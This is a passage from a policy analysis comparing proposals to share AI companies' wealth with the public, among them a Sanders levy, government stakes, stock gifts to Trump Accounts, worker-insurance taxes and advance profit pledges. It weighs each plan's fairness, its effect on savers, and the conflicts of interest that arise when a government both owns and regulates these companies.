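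The record of such promises is mixed. In 2019 OpenAI capped what its first outside investors could earn at 100 times their money, and anything above that was to go to the non-profit that controlled the company. When OpenAI reorganised in 2025, it dropped the cap and the non-profit received about a quarter of the company's shares instead. Defenders can say those shares are worth more than a claim on profits that might never come. But the company and its investors renegotiated the terms once the gains looked likely, and the public, whom the cap was supposed to benefit, had no say.

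### The plans rated on the five parts

Nobody has run an experiment on any of these plans. In the table, ratings marked "experiment" are based on a controlled test of the same principle, usually with a few dollars at stake. Those marked "poll" are based on what people told interviewers, and those marked "analogy" on how similar schemes have fared.

| | Source of the gain | Claim on the inputs | Timing | Holder | Visible return |
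|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Sanders levy** | Weak (experiment) | Middling (poll) | Weak (analogy) | Middling (poll) | Middling (analogy) |
| **Agreed federal stakes** | Strong (experiment) | Weak (poll) | Middling (analogy) | Weak (analogy) | Weak (analogy) |
| **Gifts to Trump Accounts** | Strong (experiment) | Weak (poll) | Strong (analogy) | Strong (poll) | Middling (analogy) |
| **Tax that pays for worker insurance** | Middling (experiment) | Middling (poll) | Strong (analogy) | Middling (analogy) | Strong (poll) |
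| **Promise in advance** | Strong (experiment) | Middling (analogy) | Strong (analogy) | Weak (analogy) | Weak (analogy) |

Each plan's rating on the source of the gain depends mainly on how much the plan takes. Most American spectators gave the losing worker half after a lottery, but few gave that much when the winner had performed better. A levy of half therefore suits people who think AI fortunes are pure luck, but most people see a mixture of luck and performance. Stakes of 1% to 5% are well below the fifth or so that Americans on average took from a better performer, so even people who admire the founders could accept them. A tax could take more or less than a fifth, depending on its rate.

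The Sanders levy best fits the claim to the inputs because it rests on shared human knowledge, the reason people most often choose for sharing AI wealth. However, it pays only Americans, and a promise to benefit humanity matches the claim more closely in that respect. Gifts and agreed stakes fit poorly because they are made without recognising any claim. For example, a donor who gives two shares to every child concedes nothing about who owned the other 13 billion shares. A tax to insure workers is justified by job losses, a reason fewer people choose, but it doesn't require anyone to settle who owns shared knowledge.

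The levy rates lowest on timing because it would take half of the gains that investors made under different rules, much as Australia tried to change the terms for its mining companies during a boom. Agreed stakes avoid that problem for the people who sign, but not fully for people who bought shares on the stock market without knowing that the company would hand over some of its value.

On who should hold the wealth, polls suggest that people prefer money sent straight to them over money that passes through a government. This favours accounts in children's own names. The Sanders commission rates in the middle because Verasight found that people trust the government more than the companies, though only on AI safety. Agreed stakes have no published rules about who would vote the shares. Under a promise, the company decides who gets its donations unless the contract names somebody else.

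On visible return, training and help for displaced workers are the most popular uses of money in the polls. The children's accounts are visible but offer nothing to a 40-year-old who has lost a job.

### Property rights and ordinary savers

Critics of the levy can point to an investor who bought Anthropic shares on the stock market in November. That person paid full price and gained nothing from the earlier growth but would still lose half, while a founder who sold shares at the listing would keep the money. Britain's levy on privatised utilities had the same flaw, though it took a much smaller share. The Sanders bill would also override any company rule that requires shareholders to approve new shares. The Congressional Research Service says companies or their shareholders might challenge the bill as unconstitutional.

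The best defence is that governments already take a share of company profits. Federal tax takes 21%. If a company earns $100 and pays out everything left after tax, the Treasury gets $21, the fund would get $39.50 and private shareholders would get $39.50. The public would receive 60.5% in total, less than the 78% Britain takes from oil and gas producers, which few people call theft. Economically, a stake without votes is close to a tax on future profits. The comparison doesn't extend to votes, though, because taxing a company doesn't let the government choose its board.

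Ordinary savers complicate this argument because many of them own AI companies through *index funds*, which buy every company on a list. Eight big technology companies with large AI businesses, including Nvidia, Alphabet (Google's parent) and Apple, make up more than 40% of the value of the S&P 500, an index of large American companies, according to the Congressional Research Service. After the 2026 listings, funds that hold every listed American company own SpaceX and Anthropic too. These include at least two of the four funds that the Treasury has approved for Trump Accounts (Semafor's *SpaceX No. 2 exec donates $320 million of stock to Trump Accounts*). A levy to help the public would therefore reduce children's savings in accounts that the government opened for them.

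Most savers would still gain on paper. Each American's equal share of a $7 trillion fund would be worth about $20,500. A saver with an S&P 500 fund would lose at most a fifth of its value, even if the levy applied to all eight companies in full. Savers would therefore need more than about $100,000 in the S&P 500 fund to lose more than $20,500. The actual threshold is higher because the levy would spare the companies' other businesses. Workers with large pensions would be among those who lose, along with the rich.

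But savers would see the loss on their next statement, while their share of the public fund would not appear on any statement and they could not sell it. Canadians were bad at judging whether their carbon rebate covered what the carbon charge cost them, and they had more information than these savers would have. Opponents would only need to show people their pension balances to campaign against the proposal.

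### An owner that also regulates

A government that owns shares in AI companies profits when they do well, and it also decides how strictly to regulate them. Axios noted that even small stakes would give Washington a reason to help the companies grow. Kimball (2026), in *Bernie Sanders wants the government to own AI companies*, adds that a government with a large stake has a reason never to let them fail.

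The conflict of interest grows with the size of the stake. If a new safety rule cut the value of AI companies by 5%, the Sanders fund would lose $350 billion, as much as its target payout for a year. A 2% stake in one $3 trillion company would lose $3 billion. The people receiving the payments would have the same conflict. Alaskans defend their dividend fiercely, and Americans who expected $1,000 a year from AI companies might press their representatives to regulate those companies less strictly.

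*An End to AI Competition?*, from the free-market American Action Forum, argues that the fund could weaken competition because it would put directors on the boards of rival companies and give them all the same goals. American law generally bars one person from sitting on the boards of two competitors, because rivals with a common director may stop competing. The bill forbids the commission to coordinate the companies' conduct, but it is hard to see how anybody could distinguish coordination from directors independently following the same instructions. The think tank also fears that customers would choose suppliers for their connections to the White House.

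Defenders of the bill argue that the government already profits from AI companies through taxes and still regulates them, as it does oil and tobacco companies. The bill also bans using the fund to rescue a failing company. Their more important argument is that board members who must weigh public safety could stop a dangerous product before its release, whereas a regulator may need years to write a rule. The two sides therefore disagree about whether officials with a large financial interest would use their power to stop a product. The commission's duties would give them a reason to use it, but the yearly payment would give them a reason not to. Sacks's fear that the state would use its votes to shape what AI tells people would remain even if the commission were perfectly honest about money.

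### What companies get for giving

Voluntary plans have their own conflict of interest, since the officials who welcome the gifts also make decisions that affect the givers. In June, Semafor reported in *SpaceX, US government discuss stock donation for Trump Accounts* (2026) that the administration had talked to SpaceX about donating stock, and noted that a gift would cement the reconciliation between Musk and Trump after their falling-out in 2025. When reporters asked Trump whether he had spoken to other chief executives about donating, he replied, "I speak to everybody". The Treasury secretary announced the Anthropic founder's gift.

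Zuckerman (2026), in *Should Trump set up an AI sovereign wealth fund?*, suspects that OpenAI and Anthropic may want a public stake as insurance against regulation, Chinese competition and their own difficulty making a profit. A government with money in a company has a reason to protect it from all three. That incentive exists even if everyone acts in good faith, and it applies equally to Google, Nvidia and SpaceX, which all need export licences, contracts or permits from Washington.

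None of this shows that any donor received a favour. The Dells' gift is the largest after Musk's, and their company does not build AI models. Children will own the stock whatever the donors' motives, and once the money arrives, people may care less about those motives than critics do. Still, Verasight found suspicion of AI companies' motives, which could easily extend to gifts, especially those made just before a decision that matters to the donor.

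### The change that would help each plan most

The Sanders levy would benefit most from applying only to growth after the law passed. If a company was worth $1.6 trillion on that day and $2.4 trillion ten years later, with no new money from investors, the fund would get shares worth half of the $800 billion increase, or a sixth of the company. Owners would keep everything they had when the rule changed, and a company that never grew would owe nothing. However, the fund would start empty, so it could not pay anyone $1,000 in the first year. The next best change would be to remove the voting rights from the fund's shares. That would deal with Sacks's objection and the worry about competing boards, but Sanders regards the votes as the main point.

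Government stakes agreed with companies need one published rate for every company above a certain size. At present a company could offer 1% or 5% in private, and nobody else would know what else the two sides discussed. If the government published the rate and terms in advance, gave up its voting rights and put the shares in a separate fund, a company would have much less room to trade equity for favours. A future president would also find it harder to demand more from a company that had annoyed him.

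Gifts to Trump Accounts would look more legitimate if officials stopped soliciting them from companies they regulate. An independent body could accept the stock, sell it gradually, and divide the proceeds equally among all children, including those without accounts. Selling the stock would also fit the law better, which requires the accounts to hold index funds. Companies should ask their shareholders to vote before giving newly issued shares, because the shareholders pay for the gift.

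A tax on profits or capital gains already has a familiar form and a popular use, but it lacks a date or a trigger. Amodei's condition, a large and lasting fall in the demand for labour, is too vague for a law. Congress could pass the tax now and have it start automatically when, for example, wages fell below a stated share of national income for two years. Investors would know the terms in advance, and workers would know that help was coming without a new political fight during a crisis. Wages can fall as a share of income for reasons other than AI, so the law would sometimes help people whom AI had not harmed, but that may be acceptable.

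A promise made in advance needs someone who can enforce it. A company could write the promise into a contract with an outside trust that has the right to sue and whose consent is required for any change. It should also lower the profit threshold at which the promise takes effect to a level that a very successful company might reach within a few years. A threshold of 0.1% of world output, about $120 billion in yearly profit, would already apply to Nvidia on current figures, which may be why no company is likely to volunteer first. Companies could agree to sign together so that none falls behind a rival.
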